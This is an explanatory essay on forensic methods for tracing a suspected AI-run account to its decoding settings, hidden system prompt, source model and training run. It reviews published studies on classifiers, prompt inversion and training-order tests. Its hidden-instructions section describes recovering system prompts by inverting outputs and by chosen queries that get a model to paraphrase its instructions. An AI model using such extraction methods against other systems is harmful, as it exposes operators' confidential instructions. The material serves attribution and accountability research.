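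Another way to reply is to accept that equivalent theories exist and look for evidence beyond the responses. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also pass through corresponding intermediate states. He takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who imagined a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might compute (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or the same formula with 2n − n in place of the final n. The two rules agree on every input, but the second involves additional steps.

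Extra steps usually take time. In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit was in it. Searching until the digit turns up and searching the whole list produce the same answers. But people took longer to answer when the list was longer, and the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they searched the whole list.

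Anderson could reply that a rival theory can always match the times by assuming faster or slower steps. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, answers that psychologists would prefer a theory in which response time follows from the number of operations over one that calculates it with a separate equation. Shambaugh used timing in a similar way when he argued that research done too fast for a person pointed to the agent. Publication times are much weaker evidence about the model's computation, because a post may have waited hours in a queue.

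Sternberg's result also shows that parsimony can mislead. Stopping at the matching digit would be more efficient, but people apparently don't do it. Buller concludes that simplicity alone is no reason to prefer one account of the brain's procedures over another. Training isn't guaranteed to give a neural network the simplest procedure either. Parsimony is a better argument against parts that don't affect the outputs, such as the second copy of A, although the real machine may still contain them.

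Errors can distinguish between procedures that agree whenever both are correct. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, while a procedure for long multiplication does. Someone who adds 47 and 38 and forgets to carry gets 75, which reveals more about their method than a random wrong answer would. But errors are part of the output, so observationally equivalent mechanisms make the same errors equally often.

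Knowing a model's architecture can rule out some explanations of how it works, regardless of what outputs they predict. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also from 2024, concludes that language models are broadly not lookup tables, but it relies partly on studies of their internals. Anderson likewise expected that only decisive physiological evidence could settle what form a mental representation takes. Access to a network's internals rules out many explanations, though more than one may still fit those internals.

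### Hidden inputs and interventions

The account's missing system prompt creates a further ambiguity. Suppose it always writes as a retired engineer. The developer may have fine-tuned the model to adopt that character, or an ordinary model may have received an instruction to adopt it. If x is the message the account is answering and y is its reply, the two possibilities are observationally equivalent when

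P(y | x, fine-tuned model, no instruction) = P(y | x, ordinary model, instruction)

for every x and y. Logged pairs do not help if the log leaves out the system prompt. Developers can bring about a close match deliberately by training a model to imitate its own answers under an instruction, a technique called context distillation. The outputs sometimes give a hidden instruction away, as some of fox8's refusals did, but they need not.

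An ordinary model instructed to write as an engineer and a model fine-tuned to do so could produce the same outputs. If someone removed the instruction, the ordinary model would stop writing as an engineer, while the fine-tuned one would continue. Which model produced the outputs also affects who is responsible for them, since the operator may have written the instruction and a different company may have trained the model.

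The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association concerns which things tend to occur together, as in the probability P(y | x) of an insult when someone happens to dispute a post. Intervention concerns what would follow if someone made x happen, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that, for almost all causal systems, complete knowledge at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next.

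Even a complete log of messages and replies can mislead. Suppose a model answers people who write to an account. Half of these people are on a list of the operator's opponents, and each person writes once. Of the people on the list, 80% dispute a post, compared with 20% of everyone else. The software gives the model a combative instruction whenever it answers someone on the list. With that instruction, 10% of replies contain an insult, whatever the person wrote, and without it none do. Since 80% of disputes come from people on the list, 8% of replies to disputes contain an insult, compared with 2% of replies to other messages. A model with no hidden instruction could produce the same log if it insulted people more often when they disputed a post.

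| Mechanism | Insult rate in the log: disputes | Insult rate in the log: other messages | If everyone disputed | If nobody disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes provoke insults | 8% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Hidden instruction provokes insults | 8% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

The tester cannot tell from the log which row is correct. Deciding at random who disputes a post would settle it, because the insult rates would differ under one mechanism and be equal under the other. Recording the instruction would also work, because the tester could then compare disputes with other messages among people who received the same treatment.

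A complete log makes language models easier to study than most causal systems. If the log records everything the model received, and the same model with the same settings wrote every reply, the only other influence on a reply is the random choice of tokens. That choice does not depend on who sent the message or why. So for any full input that occurs often enough, the share of logged replies that contain an insult, for example, matches the share a tester would see by sending that input deliberately. The log does not provide this share for inputs it does not contain.

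Editing the output during generation can also distinguish mechanisms that the output alone cannot. Suppose one version of the even process stores its state internally, and another works out its state by rereading its output. Each writes 01, and a tester changes the 1 to a 0 before the next symbol. The first machine is still in state B, so it must emit 1. The second rereads the string, which now ends in 0, and emits 1 with probability 1/2. Language models reread their own text in this way, so a tester who can edit a partial output and resample from it can run such an experiment.

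Even a perfect experiment may not show what caused a single post. Suppose randomized tests show that a combative instruction raises the rate of insults from 2% to 8%. Of every 100 replies with the instruction, 8 contain an insult, and at most 2 of those would have contained one anyway. The chance that the instruction was necessary for a given insult is therefore at least 6 in 8, or 75%. It could be as high as 100%, because the 2 replies that would have contained an insult without the instruction may not be among those 8.

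## Inferring settings, hidden instructions and architecture

A tester cannot use outputs to distinguish two mechanisms that have the same output distribution, but most settings an operator can change alter that distribution. For example, a model uses rare words less often with a top-p of 0.75 than with a top-p of 0.95. The tester may not know which differences to look for, so the usual approach is to generate sample outputs for each possibility and use a computer to find the differences.

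The tester lists the configurations that might have produced the record, such as three values of top-p, and generates a few thousand texts from each, using prompts as close as possible to those the account probably received. They then train a classifier on these texts, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. Before applying it to the record, they test it on generators not used in training, because a classifier can do well on new texts from the training generators by learning their quirks.

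If c is a configuration and y is a text, the classifier estimates

P(c | y) = P(y | c) P(c) / Σ_c′ P(y | c′) P(c′)

where the sum runs over the configurations in the reference set and no others. The probabilities add up to 1 even if the operator used none of these configurations, and one of them may still receive nearly all of the total. The method therefore assumes that the true configuration, or one that writes much like it, is in the set. The tester can see what happens when this assumption fails by withholding one configuration from training and giving the classifier texts from it. If it labels them with 95% confidence, then 95% confidence on the record means little.

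The term P(c) is the share of each configuration in the training texts, which may differ from its share among real operators. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of texts gives a 60% probability to a top-p of 0.75 and 40% to 0.95, but operators choose 0.95 nine times as often. The corrected odds are 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 9, so 0.95 is more likely, with a probability of 86%.

### Decoding settings

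Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*. They collected about 90,000 real articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and had Grover, a language model that writes news articles, write the same number for each configuration. In each of ten tasks, a classifier had to identify the top-p value, the top-k value, the size of the model, or how many tokens of a real article Grover had received as an opening. The table shows the best result among five types of classifier. The gain is the accuracy divided by chance, minus 1.

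| Task | Options | Chance | Best accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-p, close values | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 33.3% | 55.4% | 66% |
| Top-p, distant values | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 33.3% | 70.2% | 111% |
| Top-p, five values | 0.95 to 0.75 | 20% | 59.7% | 199% |
| Top-k, close values | 10, 20, 30 | 33.3% | 56.1% | 68% |
| Top-k, distant values | 10, 30, 50 | 33.3% | 63.9% | 92% |
| Top-k, five values | 10 to 50 | 20% | 40.5% | 102% |
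| Length of opening, distant values | 10, 50, 100 | 33.3% | 45.7% | 37% |
| Length of opening, close values | 10, 20, 30 | 33.3% | 35.1% | 5% |
| Length of opening, five values | 10 to 50 | 20% | 24.0% | 20% |
| Model size | Base, Large, Mega | 33.3% | 43.7% | 31% |

For the task with five top-k values, the paper prints a gain of 21%, which does not match its accuracies.

The decoding settings were much easier to identify than the size of the model, probably because they directly affect the choice of every word. The simplest classifier, which used only the words in an article and ignored their order, averaged 47.9% over the ten tasks, compared with 48.7% for the best of the more complex classifiers. Tay and colleagues concluded that the traces lie mostly in word choice. They also found that telling one configuration from another is much harder than telling machine from human. When they added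 the original articles as a category, the classifier identified those more than 90% of the time.

The test articles all came from the same configurations as the training articles. The results therefore show that a tester can identify which known configuration produced an article, but not how the classifier would handle a model or setting that was not in the training data.

An accuracy of 43.7% is little use for one article, but a tester with many articles can label each one and take the most common label. To see how many they need, suppose the errors split evenly, so that each of the two wrong sizes receives 28.15% of the labels. Compare the true size with one of the wrong ones. Score an article +1 if it receives the true label, −1 if it receives that wrong one and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.437 − 0.2815 = 0.1555, and its standard deviation is 0.833. Over n independent articles,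 the total averages 0.1555n, with a standard deviation of 0.833√n. The wrong size comes out ahead about 1% of the time when the average total is 2.326 standard deviations above zero:

0.1555n / (0.833√n) = 2.326

n ≈ 155

With 155 articles, the chance that either wrong size beats the true one is therefore at most about 2%.

Real documents give less information than independent ones would, because the classifier's errors on them are correlated. For example, an account that writes only about bridges may use vocabulary that the classifier associates with a larger model, so every post shifts the total score toward that size. If the scores of any two documents have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)), which never exceeds 10 however large n is. At that correlation, 155 documents count as about nine independent ones, and each wrong size scores higher than the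 true one about 28% of the time.

The classifier's errors may also favor one wrong label. If it labels 40% of the articles from the Large model as Mega and only 35% as Large, a tester who goes by the most common label will grow more certain of the wrong answer as articles are added. The tester can correct for this by comparing the mix of labels on the record with the mix that each known configuration produced in testing. But the correction works only if the test material resembles the record. A classifier trained on news articles of up to 500 tokens may make quite different errors on posts of 40 tokens.

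### Settings from known inputs and from chosen ones

A tester who has the logged inputs and a copy of the same open-weight model does not need a classifier. They run the copy on each logged input and its post, ranking the vocabulary by probability at every step. Under top-k sampling, the account can never use a token ranked below kth place. The 20,000 posts contain about 800,000 tokens. If the lowest-ranked of these is 40th, k is almost certainly 40, since sampling from the full vocabulary would probably have produced lower-ranked tokens thousands of times.

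To find top-p, the tester adds up the probabilities of all tokens more probable than the one the model wrote. Top-p sampling keeps a token only if this sum is below p, so the largest sum in the record should lie just under p. Temperature changes the probabilities, so the tester has to estimate it at the same time. The method also needs the complete input. Without the system prompt or the reasoning trace, the copy computes probabilities for a different context, and the ranks are wrong.

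Someone who can query the model doesn't need a log of its outputs, and can find k in top-k sampling without a copy of the model. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose prompts to which many answers are about equally likely, such as a request for adverbs chosen completely at random. They sent the same prompt repeatedly and kept only the first word of each answer. If k is 40, only 40 different words can appear. When all 40 are equally likely, it takes an average of 40 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40), or about 171 answers, to see every one.

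A second prompt makes it possible to distinguish top-k from top-p. Under top-k, both prompts eventually produce the same number of different words. Under top-p, the number depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability, so a prompt for adverbs produces many more different words than a prompt that ends just before the name of a month. To estimate p, the researchers needed the model's approximate probabilities for the possible answers, which they took from a similar model.

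They tested the top-k method on four open models, with values of k drawn at random between 1 and 500. The estimate was within five of the true value for 71% to 81% of the systems, depending on the model. They also tried ChatGPT, which gave only 14 of the 20 possible answers when they repeatedly asked it to roll a twenty-sided die. Four prompts gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, but the researchers could not validate them.

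A fixed record seldom allows this kind of counting, because the same context rarely comes up a hundred times, let alone one with evenly spread answers. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that a classifier that reads a long passage, like the one Tay and colleagues trained, might do better than counting when a service sends each query to one of several models at random. In that case, the repeated answers would look like top-k sampling even if every model always gave its most probable answer.

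### Architecture from pictures

Pictures can carry traces of the network that made them. Many image generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it to the size of the final picture. A crude way to double the length of a row of pixels is to insert a zero after each value and then smooth the result. If the smoothing is imperfect, a row that should be 4.5 throughout may come out as 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4. The difference is hard to see, but a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each repeating pattern is present, reveals it. For the pattern that alternates at every pixel, the transform adds the values with alternating signs. The even row gives 0, and the uneven one gives 5 − 4 + 5 − 4 + 5 − 4 + 5 − 4 = 4. In the transform of a whole picture, such patterns appear as peaks at particular frequencies, and different enlargement methods leave different peaks. Platforms that shrink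 or compress pictures can weaken or remove these traces, so the tester should look for the original files.

In 2023 Vishal Asnani and colleagues tried to predict 37 features of a generator from a picture it had made, a task they called model parsing. Eighteen are yes-or-no facts about the architecture, such as whether it uses a certain type of layer. Nine are quantities, such as the number of layers. The other ten are loss functions, the formulas that measured the network's errors during training. Their program estimated a fingerprint for each picture and predicted the features from it.

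Guo, Asnani and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network*, improved on this in two ways. Part of their network keeps the picture at full resolution, because shrinking it, as is usual, discards fine detail. They also used the tendency of features to occur together; a generator with more layers, for example, usually has more parameters. They counted how often each pair of features appeared together across 140 generators and used these counts to refine the predictions.

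They tested the program on generators not seen in training. It was correct on 77.5% of the architectural features and 83.3% of the loss functions, compared with 70.8% and 78.9% for the earlier program. For the quantities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.12. These figures need a baseline, because if three-quarters of generators share a feature, always answering yes is correct 75% of the time.

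The program may also work partly by recognising a family of generators and filling in the family's usual features. Its F1 score for architectural features, which accounts for both missed features and false alarms, was lower on an older collection of 116 generators with no diffusion models, at 74.3 out of 100 compared with 79.5. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the similar architectures of diffusion models, which make their features easier to predict. For the same reason, a new generator's features would be easy to predict if it resembled the rest of its family, but the program could get them wrong if it did not. The program also cannot report features outside its list of 37.

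The same research tested two ways of deciding whether two pictures came from the same generator, which would help a tester who suspects that a record mixes outputs from several. One compared the pictures' predicted features, and the other used a network trained to identify 125 particular generators. The two did about equally well on generators from the training set, but the identification network did much worse when at least one picture came from a generator outside it. Overall, the feature comparison was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the identification network.

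In 2025 researchers tried to infer the architecture of a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from its pictures. The model had recently begun to generate images, and outsiders disagreed about how it did so. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) describes it as reportedly autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, but this left open how it turned the pieces into pixels. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*, considered two designs. In one, the model predicts a small, blurry version of the whole picture and then a series of larger, sharper ones. In the other, it predicts a sequence of intermediate values, which a diffusion model converts into the picture.

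They generated 10,000 pictures with a program of each kind and trained a classifier to separate the two sets. They used the same prompts for both programs so that the classifier could not rely on differences in subject. The classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as coming from the diffusion design, but they do not report how often.

This is weak evidence on its own. Each design was represented by only one generator, so the classifier could have learned differences between the two programs that have nothing to do with their designs. A better test would train the classifier on several generators of each design and test it on others. The classifier also had only two categories, so it would have put any third design into one of them.

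GPT-4o may also process its pictures after generating them. When the researchers gave it a blurry picture and asked for it back unchanged, it returned a sharper one, and they suspect a built-in step that increases the resolution. The classifier might then have picked up traces of that step rather than of the generator. To support their suspicion, they cite a detector that looks for signs of enlargement, but report its accuracy on GPT-4o's pictures as 99% in the text and 78.25% in a table.

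The better evidence was an example image OpenAI had published, which contained a small diagram leading from tokens through a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and a diffusion step to pixels. Yan and colleagues call it an "easter egg". This hint does not prove how the product works, but it agrees with the classifier's result and does not depend on it. They had less evidence about how GPT-4o represents the pictures it receives, and ended with four candidate architectures.

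### Hidden instructions

Recovering a missing prompt from text also starts with examples. The tester takes a large set of prompts, has a model answer them, and trains a second model to produce the prompt when given the answers. Researchers call this inversion. For a hidden prompt x and outputs y₁ to yₙ generated independently from it,

P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ P(x) × P(y₁ | x) × … × P(yₙ | x)

so the answer depends both on how well a prompt explains the outputs and on how common such prompts were in the training set.

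Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained an inverter on 30,000 prompts, with 64 answers to each from the chat version of Llama-2, a small open-weight model. It recovered the exact wording of 21% of new prompts from the same collection, and it usually recovered the meaning. For example, it turned a wordier question about the best way to study for a test into "What is the most effective study method for a test?" Other attempts lost something important, as when a prompt asked which of two ways to clean a dirty pan was better and the recovered version listed the first way twice. Using more than 64 answers per prompt hardly improved the results.

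The results were worse on unfamiliar material. The share of exact matches fell to between 6% and 9% when the answers came from other models, and to nearly zero on prompts that real users had shared from ChatGPT. GPT-4o judged that only 44% of the prompts recovered from the ChatGPT set would produce similar outputs to the originals, compared with 83% on the original collection. The paper puts more weight on a measure of similar meaning, which stayed at 84 out of 100 on the ChatGPT prompts. But that measure is generous, since attempts to trick the model into outputting its prompt scored an average of 86 without ever recovering the exact wording.

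Zhang and colleagues also recovered system prompts, but this experiment relied on choosing the inputs. They sent four questions that a model is likely to answer by paraphrasing its instructions, such as a request for 16 short sentences describing the assistant. Posts about bridges reveal much less. The recovered prompts were also shorter than the originals, averaging 204 tokens compared with 433, so the inverter must have left out or compressed many of the details.

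No inverter can recover an instruction that had no effect on the record. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian but switch to a futurist if the user types "CHANGE". If nobody types the word, the outputs reflect only the historian role. An account's system prompt could likewise contain a rule about elections that has no effect until an election takes place.

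Later methods recover more but need more access. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the original model to generate the recovered prompt, which requires its weights. From a single answer, their method found the exact prompt 10.4% of the time on average across eight collections, compared with 4.0% for the earlier inverter. It also had trouble with unfamiliar prompts. With Qwen2-7B, its score for words shared with the true prompt was 54 out of 100 on the familiar collections and 36 on a new one. The researchers point out that some prompts can't be distinguished by their answers, since "3-1" and "1+1" both give 2.

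In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) also work from one answer, without needing the target model's weights. They generate a large amount of text with the target model, reverse the order of the tokens and train a new model on the result, so that it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next. The new model can then work backwards from an answer to one or more possible prompts. The tester must still be able to query the target model to generate the training text, or have reason to think that a similar model will do.

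A record that includes probabilities can be much more informative. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered prompts using the model's next-token probabilities over several steps of the answer. In one test, their method recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. A log with only the probability of each token the model wrote would contain far less information than the full set of probabilities they used.

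A recovered prompt does not prove that any prompt existed. An inverter always produces one, and would probably return an instruction to pose as a retired engineer even if the account's style came entirely from fine-tuning. A tester can still check how well the recovered prompt describes the account. They can recover it from half the posts, then use an open-weight model to calculate how probable the other half is with that prompt, with a rival prompt and with none. If the recovered prompt makes the remaining posts no more probable than a generic prompt does, it describes the account no better than the generic one.

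When a record of generated pictures includes the prompts, we can look for what else influenced the results. A model might respond to "President is writing a speech for the nation" with a bald president in a red tie every time. Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, search for the words that the prompt leaves out. They use CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to look for the short sequence of tokens that most improves the average match when added to the prompt. The search starts from random sequences, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It never queries the generator, so it works on a fixed record.

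In their main test, Zheng and Fang wrote an idea into the prompt that generated the pictures, then hid that idea from the search. This closely resembles a hidden instruction, but it does not show how well the method finds associations a model learned in training. The method does not distinguish hidden instructions from learned associations, because it describes only what the pictures have in common. It may also return things that any model would add, such as a desk or a flag. A tester can filter these out by running the same prompt through several other image generators and discarding whatever also appears in their pictures.

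When the prompt is missing as well, the tester has to reconstruct all of it. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) does this by first searching for a description of the subject, then trying many variations of the words that set the style.

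## Tracing the source model and its training data

A tester who recovers the prompt still has to identify the model that answered it. The model's name occasionally appears in the text, as it did in some of fox8's refusals, but usually the tester has to compare the outputs with text from known models.

### Classifiers that name a model

As with decoding settings, the tester can collect text from each candidate, train a classifier on it and apply the classifier to the record. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave all five models the same prompts, trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on another 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Related models were harder to separate. With four sizes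 of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts from the five models and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Alteration | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% |
| Remove punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Also put the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Put the letters in random order instead | 39.1% |
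| Keep only the formatting | 73.1% |
| Have another model paraphrase the text | 91.4% |
| Have another model translate it into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Have another model summarise it | 58.1% |

Most of the evidence is in the choice of words. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Paraphrasing and translation replace many of these words, so the remaining accuracy must come partly from the content of each model's text. But these classifiers were trained on text that had been paraphrased or translated in the same way. A tester who doesn't know how an operator altered the posts can't train a classifier this way.

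How easily a model can be identified also depends on the kind of writing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler classifier to identify which of eight models from different families had written an answer. Trained on three sets of prompts and tested on a fourth, the classifier was correct for 95% of answers that argued a point or gave advice. It was correct for only 36% of answers that rewrote a given text, because that task leaves the model little freedom. An account that posts arguments is therefore easier to trace than one that rewords news stories.

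Short posts are harder to trace to a model. In the main experiment, accuracy was 81.4% on unaltered answers and 55.9% after Modarres and colleagues fully paraphrased them and removed formatting, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words. With only 50 words of the altered text, accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of our 20,000 posts are shorter than 50 words, so the tester would need to pool them, but pooling does not remove errors that the posts share.

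A classifier also becomes less accurate as the models it identifies are updated. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained several classifiers on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on the three newer versions. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier fell from 99.6% to 72.0%. New subjects and a persona set by the system prompt together reduced it only to 95.0%, but adding the newer versions to these changes reduced it to 65.3%. So for the account that poses as a retired engineer, the persona is probably less of a problem than a model update that the tester's examples don't include.

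Ko and colleagues designed ATLAS to handle such changes better. It adapts a separate copy of a small language model to each family's text, then compares how probable the disputed text is under each copy. If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the GPT copy and 0.02 under the Claude copy, GPT scores 1 for that token and Claude scores about 0.1. No token can add more than 1 to a family's total, so a few odd words can't determine the result. ATLAS was right 84.3% of the time on new versions, and 74.3% when the subjects and persona changed too.

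### Why resemblance is weak evidence of origin

Like the classifiers for settings, all of these methods choose from a fixed list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training set, their classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. A tester without examples from Grok would have taken this agreement as strong evidence that the answers came from ChatGPT.

A model can also pick up another model's style through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Sun and colleagues took the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which their classifier could tell apart 96.5% of the time, and fine-tuned both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. A text's style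 may therefore come from the model that supplied the training data rather than the model that wrote the text.

This can be useful when the tester wants to find the teacher. Ko and colleagues applied ATLAS to six distilled models whose developers had named the teacher, and it attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to the teacher's family. Among commercial models with no known teacher, it attributed 93.8% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85.2% of those from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, and 90.6% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT.

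Ko and colleagues do not conclude that those companies trained on Claude's or GPT's outputs. ATLAS had only three families to choose from in this test, so one of them had to rank first. But it could also report that none of the three explained a text well. It did so for about 70% of the texts from two models with no reported distillation from these families. For the commercial models, the share was at most 0.4%. The resemblance therefore seems real, but similar training data or methods could have produced it.

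Kuditipudi and colleagues found a case in which two independently trained models resembled each other more than one of them resembled its fine-tuned version. Both models belong to Pythia, a family of open models for research, and have 1.4 billion parameters, or weights. They come from separate training runs on two versions of the same dataset. The researchers used an earlier method that scores two models by how often they produce the same tokens. The independent models scored 0.798, while one of them and its fine-tuned version scored 0.771. By the method's calculation, the independent pair's similarity would have had a probability of about one in 100,000 if neither model derived from the other.

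### Testing for a particular training run

Kuditipudi and colleagues instead looked for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. A model is trained on batches of examples, and its weights change a little after each batch. The probability it gives to a passage usually rises sharply just after it trains on that passage, then drifts back as later batches change the weights again. At the end of training, the model still gives slightly higher probabilities to recent passages than it otherwise would. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

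Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so a model with no connection to a training run is independent of the order of that run's data, even if it trained on the same documents. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the suspect model, or its text, is independent of this order. If so, every possible order is equally likely to match the suspect's behaviour, and the p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the real order's.

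Suppose a developer has six training passages, and the suspect model gives them probabilities that increase in the order she used them, except that the third and fourth are the wrong way round. Spearman's rank correlation measures the match as

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of passages and d is the difference between a passage's two ranks. Two passages are each one place out, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. Six passages can come in 720 orders. One of these matches the probabilities perfectly and five match as well as the real one, so the p-value is 6/720, or about 0.8%.

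With more passages, a computer can shuffle the order m times and count how many shuffles match at least as well as the real order. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by m + 1. For Spearman's correlation, a formula can also give the p-value. The correlations in the experiments were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but even a small correlation can be strong evidence if there are enough passages. The probability of a correlation of 0.01 or more arising by chance is about 16% with 10,000 passages and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

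#### With queries

A developer who can query the suspect model obtains the probability it gives to each of a large sample of her training passages, then correlates these with the training order. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, which adds noise. She can remove much of it by subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gives to the same passage:

score(x) = log P_suspect(x) − log P_reference(x)

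This reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, another family whose developers have released the training data and its order. They report p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, although their tables list seven exceptions. Three of the seven had p-values from 0.03 to 0.64, too high to be convincing evidence of their origin. All three were fine-tuned from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and predicted ordinary text much worse than it did, so the fine-tuning that hid their origin also damaged them. The test also appears to have exposed a labelling error. One Pythia model showed no correlation with the order of the dataset named in its documentation, but had a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the other Pythia dataset.

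If a service returns text without probabilities, the developer can send the start of a passage and check whether the next token matches the original. A test with three million passages from OLMo's training data, using one response to each, gave a p-value of 0.00016.

#### With text alone

Someone who has only text from the suspect model cannot compute a training passage's probability under that model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods that instead look for signs of the training order in the text itself.

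The simpler method counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. The developer divides her training data into batches and keeps them in order. For each batch, she counts how many n-grams of up to eight tokens also occur in the suspect's text, then correlates these counts with batch position. If her model wrote the text, later batches should contain slightly more matches.

They tested this on a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, saved after 100,000 training batches. Versions saved later in the same run stood in for a model that a suspect had trained further. The table gives the median p-value over ten trials.

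| Tokens of text | Unmodified model | After 10% more training | After 20% more training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 640,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 6.4 million | 0.0020 | 0.093 | 0.084 |
| 19.2 million | 0.00026 | 0.044 | 0.087 |

Even if an unmodified copy of this model had written all of our account's roughly 800,000 tokens, the test would probably not have detected it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest the test would be more useful for estimating how much of a whole platform's text comes from a particular model.

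The second method needs much less text but much more computation. The developer goes back to a version of her model saved shortly before the end of training and repeats the last part several times, with the same data in a different random order each time. This gives her copies that differ from the original only in what they saw most recently. She then calculates the log-probability of the suspect's text under the original, L₀, and under each copy, and computes

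z = (L₀ − average over the copies) / standard deviation over the copies

Suppose the original gives −1,002 and four copies give −1,004, −1,005, −1,005 and −1,006. The copies average −1,005 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so z is about 3.7. Text from an unrelated model should be no more probable under the original than under the copies, so a high z suggests that the text came from the original.

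Repeating the last 2% of training on a 3-million-parameter model gave p-values below 0.001 from as few as 320 tokens, about eight posts. For larger models, Kuditipudi and colleagues used existing versions of OLMo 2 that the developers had trained on different shuffles of the same final data. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.0014 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials with the 1-billion-parameter model gave p-values above 0.14.

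The OLMo p-values also overstate the evidence. Only two copies were available for comparison, and Kuditipudi and colleagues converted z to a p-value as though it followed a normal distribution. A standard deviation calculated from two numbers is often far too small by chance, which makes z too large. If the three models' log-probabilities are normally distributed, a z that converts to 0.0014 would occur about 12% of the time with unrelated text. The low medians over ten trials suggest that the method detects something, but a tester who got 0.0014 from a single record would need more copies to rely on it.

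Further fine-tuning weakens this method too. On the small model, the test lost its power once the suspect had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used, even with 32,000 tokens of text. Fine-tuning the original and the copies on the suspect's text before comparing them helped with smaller changes, but only with a lot of text.

Both methods require the suspected model's training data in its original order, and the second also requires a copy of the model saved partway through training. The tester with the 20,000 posts therefore can't use either method to check for ChatGPT, though OpenAI could. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that developers who don't want to release everything could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could verify a result.

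A low p-value shows that the text depends on the training run in some way. The operator might be using the developer's model, a fine-tuned version of it, or perhaps a model that learned from its outputs. A high p-value does not rule out any of these. Testers who check several models also need to correct for the number of tests, because out of twenty unrelated models, one is expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

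### Memorised passages

One long match can reveal more than millions of short ones. Language models occasionally reproduce passages from their training data word for word, even in contexts unlike the original. Suppose one of the posts contains a 30-token description of a bridge failure that also appears on an obscure engineering forum. The tester can estimate the probability of a chance match using an open-weight model that probably did not train on the forum. If that model gives the passage a probability of 10⁻²⁵ in the context of the post, coincidence is implausible, even across 800,000 tokens. A stock phrase of the same length might be so probable that a match would be worthless as evidence.

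Even after the tester rules out coincidence, the model may have copied the passage from its input rather than memorised it during training. The software may have fetched the forum page, the operator may have put it in the system prompt, or the person the account was replying to may have quoted it. A log of the complete input would settle this. Without one, the tester can check the conversation and the dates. If the forum page appeared the day before the post, for example, the passage almost certainly came from the input.

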